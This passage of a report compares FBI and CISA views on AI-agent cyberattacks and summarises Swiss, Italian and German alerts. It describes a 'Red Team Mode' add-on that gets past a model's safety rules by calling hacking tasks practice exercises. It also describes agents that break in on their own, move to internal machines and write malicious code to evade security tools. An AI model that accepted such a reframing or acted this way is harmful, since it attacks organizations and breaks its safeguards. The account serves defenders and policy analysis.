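### A shift in attacks, or the same attacks faster?

The FBI and CISA seem to disagree about how much has changed. The FBI describes a "broader shift" and says attackers keep changing their tactics, techniques and procedures (their methods of attack). CISA says the frameworks "do not change" those methods or the vulnerabilities attackers target. Katmor and Guccione agree with CISA.

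Most of the apparent conflict between the FBI and CISA comes from describing different things. The FBI describes a change in who does the work, which is increasingly software, while CISA describes what the software does to its targets. The FBI's PSA lists activities such as password spraying, probing login pages and searching public certificate records, all of which attackers did by hand or with scripts before language models. When an agent guesses a company's passwords, the company faces an old technique, even if the same agent is trying 200 other companies that week.

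CISA's statement is less certain in marginal cases. If agents regularly find previously unknown flaws, as Cairn allegedly did in the attacks on Asian universities, the vulnerabilities that attackers target will change too. CISA says the frameworks increase the variety of attack paths, so defenders may face a route they haven't seen before, even if they know each step. The PSA also covers prompt injection against companies' own AI tools, which is a newer kind of attack. CISA's statement doesn't deny that, since it is about the frameworks.

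CISA's framing is the better guide to preventing a break-in, and the FBI's is the better guide to how quickly an organization has to react to one. Either can mislead on its own. Someone who reads only CISA's sentence might conclude that last year's response plan is still good enough, even if it needs three hours of approvals. Someone who reads only about the FBI's "shift" might look for new products before closing an old supplier portal.

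### Alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany

European agencies had issued similar warnings before the PSA. In late November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed its first cases of attacks in which an AI agent helped carry out the intrusion. Otto reports that the attacks affected organizations and critical infrastructure operators in at least two sectors. Paganini (2026), in *Switzerland Confirms First AI-Agent Cyberattacks on Local Organisations*, adds that the agency urged organizations to patch Internet-facing systems within 24 hours. By comparison, the shortest deadline in CISA's directive is three days. Many organizations would struggle to test a patch properly in 24 hours.

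According to Otto, Italy's national cybersecurity agency saw a campaign that used DeepSeek Harness, which isn't on CISA's list, with an add-on called "Red Team Mode". The add-on's built-in instructions tell the model to treat hacking tasks as practice exercises, which bypasses the model's safety rules. One of the system's six agents assigned tasks and reviewed the results, while the other five gathered information, mapped targets, looked for flaws, broke in and maintained access.

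After breaching one machine, these agents used it to reach others that had no direct connection to the Internet, which Talos had expected to see only later. According to the Italian agency, the agents worked side by side with no person helping them and needed only hours to compromise "large numbers" of systems. They sometimes wrote malicious code on the spot to get past security tools. This is stronger official support for the word "autonomous" than anything in the PSA, at least for the intrusion itself. But Otto doesn't give a figure for "large numbers" or say who chose the targets.

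The Italian agency also said the frameworks give less experienced attackers a reach they rarely had before. Gray's forum posts complicate this claim, since people who had mastered the tools wouldn't need to look for tutors. Both accounts can be right if the frameworks reduce the skill an attack requires without eliminating it.

The German warning was mainly a forecast. Claudia Plattner, president of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), said that if autonomous attacks become available "at bargain prices", Germany may have to prepare for "an avalanche of new cyberattacks". The tools are already cheap, and a hosted service of the kind Gray is watching for could sell criminals the knowledge many of them still lack.
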